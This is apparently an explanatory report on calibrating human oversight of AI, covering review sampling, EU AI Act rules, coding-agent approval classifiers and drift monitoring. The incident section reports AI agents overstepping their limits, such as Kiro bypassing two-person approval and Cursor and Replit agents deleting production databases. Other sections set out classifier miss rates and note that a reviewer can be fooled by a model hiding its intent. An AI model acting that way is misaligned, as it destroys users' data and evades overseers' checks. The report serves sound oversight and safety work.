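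The best policy is now for caseworkers to review only the 2,000 recommended refusals. They catch 30 errors worth €63,000, but they also turn about ten correct refusals into wrongful approvals, which costs €1,000, and their time costs €12,000. The gain is about €50,000. Reviewing the 2,000 least certain cases would gain only about €18,000 if they contained the usual mix of refusals and approvals, partly because caseworkers would sometimes turn a correct approval into a wrongful refusal. The recommended refusals are worth reviewing because a wrongful refusal does much more damage than a wrongful approval, even though the refusals are no more likely to be wrong than the approvals.

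Even the estimated cost of €2,100 per wrongful refusal is doubtful, because it averages a few evictions with many refusals that applicants soon overturn. The office can't make up for an eviction by saving money elsewhere. The applicant may also have a right to the benefit, an explanation or a hearing, which the office must respect even when doing so costs more than it saves. Calculating in euros also makes people with small claims seem less worth protecting.

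Errors can be concentrated in one group. Among the 8,000 most certain cases, a 2.5% error rate means 200 errors. Suppose 100 of these fall on 400 self-employed applicants, who then face an error rate of 25%, compared with 1.3% for everyone else. The calculation gives the same answer whether the errors are concentrated like this or spread evenly. A random audit of 400 cases would include only about 20 self-employed applicants and find about five errors among them, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to measure the problem. The office could deliberately audit more self-employed applicants, as long as it adjusted for this when estimating the overall error rate.

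Small harms can also add up. If the tool underestimates the rent by €5 a month in 3,000 approved cases, the tenants together lose €15,000 a month. Reviewing a case costs €6, more than the €5 it would recover for one month, and few tenants would appeal over €5. An analyst could find the pattern by comparing the tool's rent figures with the tenancy agreements, and have the supplier fix it. But the calculation counts only reviews of individual files, so it would never lead the office to hire that analyst.

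The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the office changes its reviews. Caseworkers who meet an error in one of every seven files might be more alert than those who meet one in every 20. Or they might catch a smaller share of the errors, because the cases that confuse the tool may confuse them too. The office would have to plant errors again after the change to find out.

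### Fixed minimums

A legislator can require some oversight whatever the cost calculation shows. The human oversight rules for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* are mostly flexible. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

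- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

These requirements give overseers the means to act but don't set how many cases they must review. The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the postponement of the high-risk rules, including this two-person check, for delaying important safeguards.

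How much the second person helps depends on how independent the two judgments are. If each person independently catches 30% of false matches, both will miss 49% of them (70% × 70%), so the combined catch rate is 51%. If the second person always agrees with the first, the combined rate stays at 30%. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, since a match that looks convincing to one person is likely to look convincing to the other. The second check can also increase the number of true matches wrongly rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 2% of them, together they reject up to 4%.

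There is a good case for minimums like this. An organisation that rates its own risks has a reason to rate them low, and a minimum limits how much it can gain by doing so. A minimum also protects people whose rights the organisation might otherwise trade against its costs. Finally, an inspector can far more easily check whether two people signed than whether the organisation chose a sensible value for an error.

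But a minimum that is easy to inspect is also easy to fake, because two people can sign an identification within seconds and the record will still look perfect. It can also take time away from more useful work. If the law made the housing office review every file, caseworkers would spend four fifths of their time on approvals and might have too little left to phone a refused applicant's employer. Green's objection also applies, since a required signature can make a poor system look safe.

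The two-person rule need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception weakens the rule where it matters most, because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest, as happened in Detroit. The exception makes sense if a second check would cause a dangerous delay, but it is harder to defend for an investigation that lasts weeks.

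Fixed minimums seem most justified for a small number of decisions with severe consequences, while oversight for the rest can be set by calculation. For the housing office, a reasonable minimum would be for a caseworker to read the file before any refusal goes out. The office should also test caseworkers regularly with planted errors, because they can read a file without noticing what is wrong with it.

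### What deployed systems do

Organisations rarely publish how they oversee their AI systems. Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, interviewed practitioners about 20 systems in use and drew a diagram of each workflow with them. They sorted the systems by what a human can do to the final output:

| Human role | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None: the AI output is final | 4 | A report on an older person's physical risks |
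| Decides only when the AI can't act alone | 4 | An insurance claims classifier |
| Approves or rejects the AI output | 5 | A credit lending classifier |
| Does the work and may use the AI output | 7 | A chest X-ray abnormality detector |

The workflows often combine oversight choices in ways that these four groups don't capture. In the credit system, factors such as loan size determine how many credit officers must review an application, so the independence and depth of review increase with the stakes. The system that reports on older people's risks uses two AI models, and humans oversee its information gathering but not its analysis. A physiotherapist checks the first model's animation of the person's movements and can ask for a new recording, but nobody checks the second model's risk report.

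The insurance system resembles the housing office's selective review. If a claim is simple and the AI is confident that it should be denied, the system denies it without human involvement. Otherwise a claims analyst decides. Customers can appeal. This saves analysts' time, but it automates the decision that hurts customers and relies on them to notice mistakes. Jorgensen and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented content moderation system that takes more care over removals than the insurance system does over denials. One moderator can decide to leave a post up, but if that moderator thinks it breaks the rules, a second must check before the platform removes it.

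All four systems without human control over the output were subject to regulation, the strictest kind of institutional oversight in the study. Regulation may make up for the missing reviewer in some cases, such as by requiring tests before use. Most practitioners could name regulations or industry standards that they followed, but couldn't point to any best-practice guidelines for governing AI. Some didn't realise until midway through the interview that their system contained several models. An organisation in that position can't easily know which stages a human checks.

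The human roles in Fabric describe what a person can do, so they can't show how much the AI influences decisions. A radiologist who writes the final report belongs in the group with the most human control even if the AI output changes many of the findings. The same group includes a chatbot for people who need help with family court. The human in control there is apparently the person asking for help, who can keep chatting or ask a human instead, but who may be the least able to tell that an answer is wrong.

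The 20 systems aren't a representative sample, since Jorgensen and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and sent more than 80 invitations. They also relied on practitioners' accounts and didn't study whether any of the oversight worked. Fabric is therefore a useful source of designs to consider, but an organisation can't justify its choice by pointing to a similar design there.

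### The written justification

An organisation should write down why it chose its oversight model, so that someone else can challenge the reasons. A checklist from EDPS (2026) calls for oversight that is clearly defined, properly documented and proportionate to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high. The housing office's justification might contain these entries:

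| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | First decisions on housing benefit by trained caseworkers; the fraud unit may not use the output |
| Influence | The tool changes about 12% of decisions, measured by hiding its recommendation in 500 random cases |
| Stakes | Wrongful refusal: €2,100 on average, sometimes loss of a home. Wrongful approval: €100 |
| Share and timing | All 2,000 recommended refusals before the letter goes out; a random 400 of the 8,000 approvals each month |
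| Depth | Ten minutes for a refusal, including a comparison of the income figure with the payslip; 50 minutes for an audited approval |
| Independence | Auditors from another team, who don't see the recommendation |
| Power | Caseworkers can reverse any decision; the head of audit can suspend the tool |
| Evidence | Caseworkers catch about 30% of planted errors (24% to 36%) |
| Fixed minimums | A person reads every file before a refusal |
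| Remaining harm | About 70 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful approvals a month |
| Alternatives rejected | Full review; review of the least certain cases; no tool |
| Approval | Name of the person who accepts the remaining harm, and the date |

For each figure, the office should record where it came from and how uncertain it is. Someone outside the department that pays for the reviews should set the figure for the cost of a wrongful refusal, ideally after hearing from tenants, because the choice to review refusals depends on it and the office's managers have an interest in keeping it low. The office should also explain why it rejected each alternative. To reject "no tool", it would have to show that caseworkers working alone would make more mistakes, or more harmful ones.

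The entry for remaining harm is the hardest to defend. IMDA advises organisations to decide explicitly whether the risk left after all their precautions is tolerable. Here, 70 people a month would be wrongly refused even after a caseworker had read their file. Writing down that number may lead the office to reconsider how thoroughly it reviews each file, an option it would miss if it considered only how many files to review. If caseworkers could catch 60% of wrongful refusals by spending longer on each file and phoning employers, they would prevent another 30 a month, worth €63,000. Across 2,000 files, that would justify spending up to €31.50 more on each, or about 50 extra minutes.

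## When should people stop approving each step an AI agent takes?

A caseworker in the invented housing-benefit office reviews one recommendation per application, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions in a single task. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and repeats until it finishes or needs help. Most of the evidence on approving such steps comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer.

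Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed the user a permission prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could approve the action, reject it or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. To fix one bug, the agent might edit two files, run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again, with a prompt at nearly every step. The number of prompts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, even if only one or two steps could do damage. The agent also waits at each prompt until the user answers, so nobody can leave it to work overnight. When a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

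### Anthropic's case for an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work.

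Many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, which fits the company's February finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do nearly as much.

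The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of careless clicking than it looks. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans has a similar problem, because a user who sees no danger in a plan can still reject it to get a different design. Still, the comparison suggests that people pay attention when they have an opinion about the question.

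Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because it was a planted-error test in which the right answer was known. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.) The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

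| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

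### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do commands covered by a narrow rule that the user has set.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

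The classifier first works out what an action would do, including the effects of any script the agent has written. It then checks the action against more than 20 rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation and skipping safeguards on shared systems. If a rule applies, the classifier looks for an exception and for evidence that the user authorised this particular action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) and the agent tries to delete some from the shared server, the classifier should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

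The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

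When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. A classifier that misses one dangerous command in ten may be good enough for a test folder, where the developer can start again, but not for a customer database. Because people in an experiment missed almost nine in ten, the advice makes sense only if people who review production changes are far more careful than the testers were. Anthropic seems to believe they can be, since it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

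### Typical review and careful review

The experiment compared the classifier with typical review, not with the best review an organisation could arrange. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and they may not have known which files mattered. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of some customer records has much more reason to stop. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Developers probably do better than 13.6% on their own projects, but the study can't show how much better.

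Anthropic also didn't test people with better support, such as plain-language explanations or the immediate feedback that airport screeners get after a miss. Fewer prompts alone wouldn't be enough, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, and it may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click.

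The results don't include how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier rejected during the study, so the classifier might have done well just by blocking many commands. The 0.4% rate in the earlier test makes this unlikely, though that test used different actions.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that the classifier would probably still beat a typical user in a less favourable test. A study by another organisation, with developers working on their own projects, would give better evidence of how the classifier compares with careful users.

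The figures from real sessions are harder to interpret because users chose how to supervise the agent. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and could have a higher rate of harm than auto mode sessions even if manual review were excellent.

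Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. A reviewer is more useful if they have information that the classifier lacks, for instance that a server labelled "test" is in fact live. For production changes, the safest arrangement is probably a classifier plus a reviewer with that kind of knowledge. However, users who switch to manual approval seem to lose the classifier's check.

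### OpenAI's reviewer at the boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on fixed limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a "sandbox" determines what the agent can do, such as which folders it can write to, and a separate policy determines when it must ask for approval. In Auto-review, a mode OpenAI released in April 2026, a second AI agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. Only the reviewer changes, and the sandbox stays the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

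Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| Runs inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approves it | 713 |
| The reviewer denies it and Codex finds a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denies it and Codex asks the user | 3 |

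With manual approval, the user would have had 720 prompts instead of three. The reviewer approved 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did, but it also denied 90% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all requests and still catch most violations, so Anthropic's 97% figure doesn't show whether people were reading the prompts.

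Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 may well think harder about each. But neither company's account includes a catch rate for people who see only the few cases an automated reviewer sends them. An organisation would need that figure most before relying on those people.

Most actions in the example had no reviewer. The sandbox limits the damage they can do immediately, but a subtle error in a file can still cause harm later if nobody checks the finished work. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, since its requests might look harmless.

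### Has oversight moved or shrunk?

Supporters of these systems argue that oversight has moved to places where people's judgement is more useful. A person approves the agent's plan before it starts, sets boundaries it must stay within while it works, and checks the result afterwards. Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, lets the user edit the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

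The opposing view is that people oversee less when they approve only the plan and check the finished work. A plan to "remove unused data" doesn't list the delete commands, because the agent chooses them later. Checking the finished work comes too late if one of those commands permanently deleted data that was still needed. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people lose track of what an agent is doing, and that worry would also apply to someone who sees only the plan and the result.

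When people should stop approving each step depends a lot on whether anyone really checks the result. AI laboratories are a useful example because agents write so much of their code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Developers submit such code as a "pull request", a proposed change that normally needs approval before it joins the shared code.

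Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck, with developers skimming many pull requests. The company was running an automated reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic described approving them as "still a human call".

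By July, people no longer reviewed every change to Claude Code. Cat Wu, who works on the product, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that a named "code owner" still reviews every critical change to its core, while Claude alone reviews some changes to the "outer layers". The team began with human review of everything and dropped it for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues there. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for future versions of the reviewer. Wu said the general aim was a world in which people don't need to be in the loop. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* similarly reserves human review for work that needs expertise, such as security-sensitive code and legal risk.

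It is much better to remove human review one file at a time, based on a measured catch rate, than to remove it everywhere because people are busy. But the rate includes only errors that someone has found. If Claude and the human reviewers both miss an error, the rate stays at 100% until the error causes trouble. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that the automated reviewer would have stopped about one in three. Engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, but the other two thirds would have got past both the engineers and the automated reviewer.

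OpenAI reports that Codex reviews all of its internal pull requests, and one team has made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. At nearly 700 lines per pull request, each engineer would have needed to read over 2,000 lines a day to check everything. Agents do almost all the reviewing instead. Lopopolo says people are still in the loop, but "at a different layer of abstraction", where they set priorities, define what counts as acceptable and validate outcomes.

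This approach may be reasonable for an internal test product whose mistakes are easy to correct. Lopopolo warns against assuming it would work elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent such a codebase will remain over the years.

Both views are right about different parts of the work. At the core of Claude Code, oversight has moved from single commands to finished changes, which a responsible person still reads. In the outer layers and in much of Lopopolo's project, human oversight has shrunk and automated review has replaced it. This could make the software safer if the automated reviewer catches more problems than human reviewers would. But an organisation that makes this choice should justify it with the automated reviewer's catch rate, and shouldn't claim that a person checks the work.

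### Which steps still need a person

Singapore's framework for AI agents, which the technology regulator IMDA updated in May 2026, also treats continuous human oversight of every step as impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, paying someone or sending a message;
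- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Anthropic's default is less strict about irreversible actions, because the classifier can allow many of them if it judges that the user asked for them. Some customers have added their own checkpoints. Vorwerck reports that Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to checking by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their examples don't show how common such precautions are.

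IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, and that reviewers may need to edit a plan rather than just accept or reject it. It says the system should refuse by default if the approver is unreachable. IMDA wants organisations to track override rates and response times, and treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But Codex's automated reviewer also denies very few requests, so a low rate isn't enough to show that people are rubber-stamping, and an organisation would need to plant errors to find out.

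Suppose the housing office replaced its tool with an agent that took 20 actions per application, or 200,000 a month. Approving each in five seconds would take about 278 hours, nearly as long as the 333 hours that caseworkers need to read all 2,000 recommended refusals. The office could instead divide the actions like this:

| Agent's action | Check |
|---|---|
| Read the documents and extract the income | No prompt; a caseworker compares the figure with the payslip before any refusal |
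| Save a draft in the case file | No prompt, since anyone can undo it |
| Email the applicant's employer | A caseworker approves it first, because it reveals the claim and nobody can take it back |
| Open an unrelated applicant's file | The system blocks it |
| Send a refusal | A caseworker reads the file first |

If one application in 20 needed an email to an employer, caseworkers would approve 2,500 steps a month (500 emails and 2,000 refusals) instead of 200,000.

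### Permissions that outlast their task

Checkpoints and boundaries work only if the agent's permissions still match its task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, some of which overlapped. In 44 incidents, a permission granted for one purpose had extended to something else, and 28 of those involved agents with high autonomy. The cases help show how this problem happens, but they can't show how often, because the counts depend on what journalists and others chose to report.

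An agent that inherits a person's access can bypass an existing approval step. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was fixing a bug with the elevated permissions of an engineer at AWS, the company's cloud business. Those permissions let it bypass Amazon's rule that two people must approve a production change. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

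An access key can also allow more than its purpose requires. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a routine task for a company called PocketOS when it used a key issued for managing web domains. The key also allowed destructive changes to live systems, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

Earlier approvals can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's test of 52 real cases, the classifier missed some because it treated approval of one action as consent to a later, similar one. Saved rules last even longer. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules, such as permission to run anything through Python, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who follows Anthropic's advice and returns to manual approval for a production change might see no prompt before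 a Python script alters the database. In June, nearly half of command-line users had a rule this broad, and they would need to delete it before manual approval would cover the actions it allows.

IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. Those permissions should expire after a set time or session, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them to another agent. IMDA also advises against letting users give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule wouldn't have stopped Kiro, because the engineer did have the access, but limiting Kiro's permissions to the bug fix might have stopped it.

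One of IMDA's case studies shows how uneven such limits can be. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards, since a command can do far more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again if a command looks suspicious, for instance when the agent adds a second instruction to a download that the developer had approved.

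Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than limits on access. Wang and colleagues describe how a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. They argue that users need more options between letting an agent run freely and shutting it down. In the housing office, each application could get a temporary agent account that can read only that applicant's file, can't send a refusal and expires when the caseworker signs the decision. An agent started by a caseworker who can suspend payments would then not automatically gain that power.

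## When should the level of oversight be reviewed?

An oversight model suits the system as it was when the organisation approved it. Erpenbach argued in July 2026 that a system can keep its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while its practical role quietly changes. She proposes a periodic "functional continuity review" to check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the organisation signed it off. The review can show that a procedure no longer covers what the system does, which an ordinary compliance check can miss because it only tests whether people followed the procedure.

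Erpenbach wrote for company boards and offered only principles. She gives no test for when a role has changed and no evidence that such reviews work, so an organisation has to develop its own method.

### A review in four steps

Suppose the invented housing-benefit office reviews its tool a year after approving it. The reviewers start from the written justification and then:

1. compare the approved use with what staff now do, by watching them work as well as reading the procedure;
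2. list new users and later decisions, by tracing where the tool's outputs go;
3. measure influence and the catch rate again, with the same methods as before so that the figures are comparable;
4. decide whether to keep, tighten, relax or withdraw each use.

The results might look like this:

| Use | At approval | A year later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | Ten minutes per file; caseworkers catch 30% of planted errors | Six minutes per file; they catch 20% | Tighten: restore the ten minutes and test again |
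| Recommended approvals | 5% wrong; monthly audit of 400 | 2% wrong in 4,800 audited files | Relax: audit 200 a month |
| Phone enquiries | Staff see the status of a claim but not the recommendation | No change | Keep |
| Choosing households to inspect | Not allowed | 400 inspections a month start from a flag | Withdraw until someone reviews this use |

A single assessment of the whole tool would have hidden most of these changes. The reviewers also need to know how large a change must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Hiding the recommendation in 500 random cases measures influence to within about three percentage points, so a rise from 12% to 14% between two measurements could easily be chance. The fall in the catch rate from 30% to 20%, measured with 200 planted errors each time, is probably not due to chance.

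### What should start a review

A scheduled review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem. How often to hold one depends on how fast harm builds up between reviews. Suppose the tool makes 100 wrongful refusals a month, and the share that human overseers catch falls from 30% to 20%. Ten more wrongful refusals then go uncorrected each month. With yearly reviews, such a fall would go unnoticed for six months on average and harm 60 people. With quarterly reviews, it would harm about 15.

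Suppose a full review takes 150 hours, mostly spent deciding cases without the tool and reviewing planted errors. At the office's staff costs, three extra reviews a year come to about €16,000. Preventing 45 wrongful refusals at €2,100 each is worth about €94,500. Quarterly reviews would therefore pay for themselves if they caught a fall like this once every five or six years.

Some events shouldn't wait for the next scheduled date. Erpenbach wants organisations to treat material model updates, changes of supplier and new integrations as events that may reopen approval, instead of as maintenance. The housing office could add several more, each with a quick first check:

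| Event | First check |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Run 1,000 closed cases through both versions and read those where the recommendations differ |
| The tool starts using new data, such as bank statements | Find out whether caseworkers can see and verify the same data |
| Another system connects to the tool | Ask its owner which decisions the output now affects |
| Volume rises or staff numbers fall by a fifth | Recalculate the time available per file, then plant errors |
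| Complaints or successful appeals cluster | Reread those files and look for a shared cause |
| A serious incident occurs | Suspend the affected use and hold a full review |

Event triggers work only if somebody reports the event. The fraud unit's nightly copying job was a new integration, but nobody told the people who ran the tool. A supplier can also update a model without announcing it, so the office's contract should require notice.

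### An alarm on the override rate

A measured trigger starts a review when a figure moves further than chance would explain. Suppose caseworkers see all 10,000 recommendations a month and normally override 200 of them, or 2%. If each case is independent, the standard error is:

- √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

A limit three standard errors below 2% is about 1.6%, or 158 overrides. If nothing had changed, the rate would fall below that limit by chance about once in 60 years of monthly checks. With a limit of two standard errors, this would happen about once in four years. An office that used the two-standard-error limit for ten separate figures would get a false alarm every four or five months, and its staff might start ignoring the alarms.

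The formula probably makes the limit too tight. Override rates also vary with the mix of applicants and with who is on holiday, so the office should use its actual month-to-month variation if that is larger than the formula assumes. It also needs a baseline from several months. If the 2% came from one month, it would be uncertain, and the limit would have to be about 1.4%. A small office with 500 cases a month would need to combine several months, because its limit would be so low that only a month without any overrides would cross it.

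Now suppose the rate falls to 1.4%, or 140 overrides, against a well-established baseline. Something has probably changed, but either of these explanations fits:

| | Before | Better tool | More deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Share of them that caseworkers catch | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 | 50 |
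| Total overrides | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 400 | 260 | 460 |

The investigators should first check whether the office has changed how it records overrides, which takes about an hour. After that, planting errors is the quickest useful test. With 200 planted errors, the office has about an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 18% from one of 30%. Measuring the tool's error rate directly would take far longer. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3%, the office would have to establish the right answer in about 1,500 files before the change and another 1,500 after it.

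If the catch rate is still about 30%, deference probably hasn't grown, and either the tool has improved or the applications have become easier. If the catch rate has fallen, files decided without the recommendation can show whether caseworkers have lost skill or stopped checking.

The alarm can also fail to go off when decisions get worse. Suppose an update raises the number of wrong recommendations from 500 to 750 while the catch rate falls from 30% to 20%. Caseworkers still correct 150 errors and overturn 50 correct recommendations, so the override rate stays at 2%, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 400 to 650. Missed changes like this are the main reason to keep scheduled reviews even with good alarms.

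### Why slow drift needs the original baseline

If caseworkers make five fewer overrides each month than in the month before, a monthly total of 200 falls to 140 after a year. An office that compares each month with the previous one would probably never notice the decline, because chance alone moves the monthly total by about 14.

If each month's total were compared with the original 200, it would fall below the limit of 158 in the ninth month. Adding up the monthly shortfalls would detect the decline sooner. By the sixth month, the office would have recorded 105 fewer overrides than expected, just over three times the variation that chance would produce in that sum.

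Resetting the baseline too often has the same effect as comparing neighbouring months. If the office reset it every six months, the rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points between resets, too little to set off the alarm, so the office could approve a long decline in small steps. It should therefore set a new baseline only after tests have explained the change, and keep the old one on record.

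### When a new use brings new legal duties

In the EU, a change in use can also change who has to comply with the law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which an organisation that uses an AI system can take on the duties of a provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk.
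- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

Changing a system's purpose is probably the easiest way to become the provider of a high-risk system by accident. Suppose the housing office licenses a general-purpose assistant to draft letters, and a team leader later sets it up to read applications and recommend refusals. The office would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original supplier would have to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But if the supplier had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it would owe none of this help, and the office could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

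It is less clear what happens when staff gradually change how they use a tool without anyone building anything new. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of recruiters who ask a general assistant to compare candidates' CVs but rank the candidates by hand. The paper warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. That concern is fair, but a high threshold would miss the gradual changes in use that functional continuity reviews are meant to catch. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

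The housing tool is already high-risk, so the office has to watch for substantial modifications to it. These are changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification. According to the paper, it is less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off through the supplier's own settings page would count as one, although that could also change who gets a job.

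CERRE also suggests that official guidance should list changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance. If regulators agreed, an office that cut its review from ten minutes to two minutes might have to reassess a system even if its software hadn't changed.

### Approving changes in advance

A provider can avoid some reassessments by planning for changes. For a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale, the AI Act doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the initial assessment. The FDA has a similar arrangement for AI-enabled medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what effects they could have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without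 a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

Under a plan like this, agreed with the housing office, the supplier could retrain the tool on recent applications without approval if the error rate on a fixed set of test cases stayed below 5%, both overall and for self-employed applicants. Adding bank statements or a new group of users would still need approval. However, a provider has an incentive to write its plan broadly, and CERRE points out that the scope of the initial assessment determines what reassessment work others must do.

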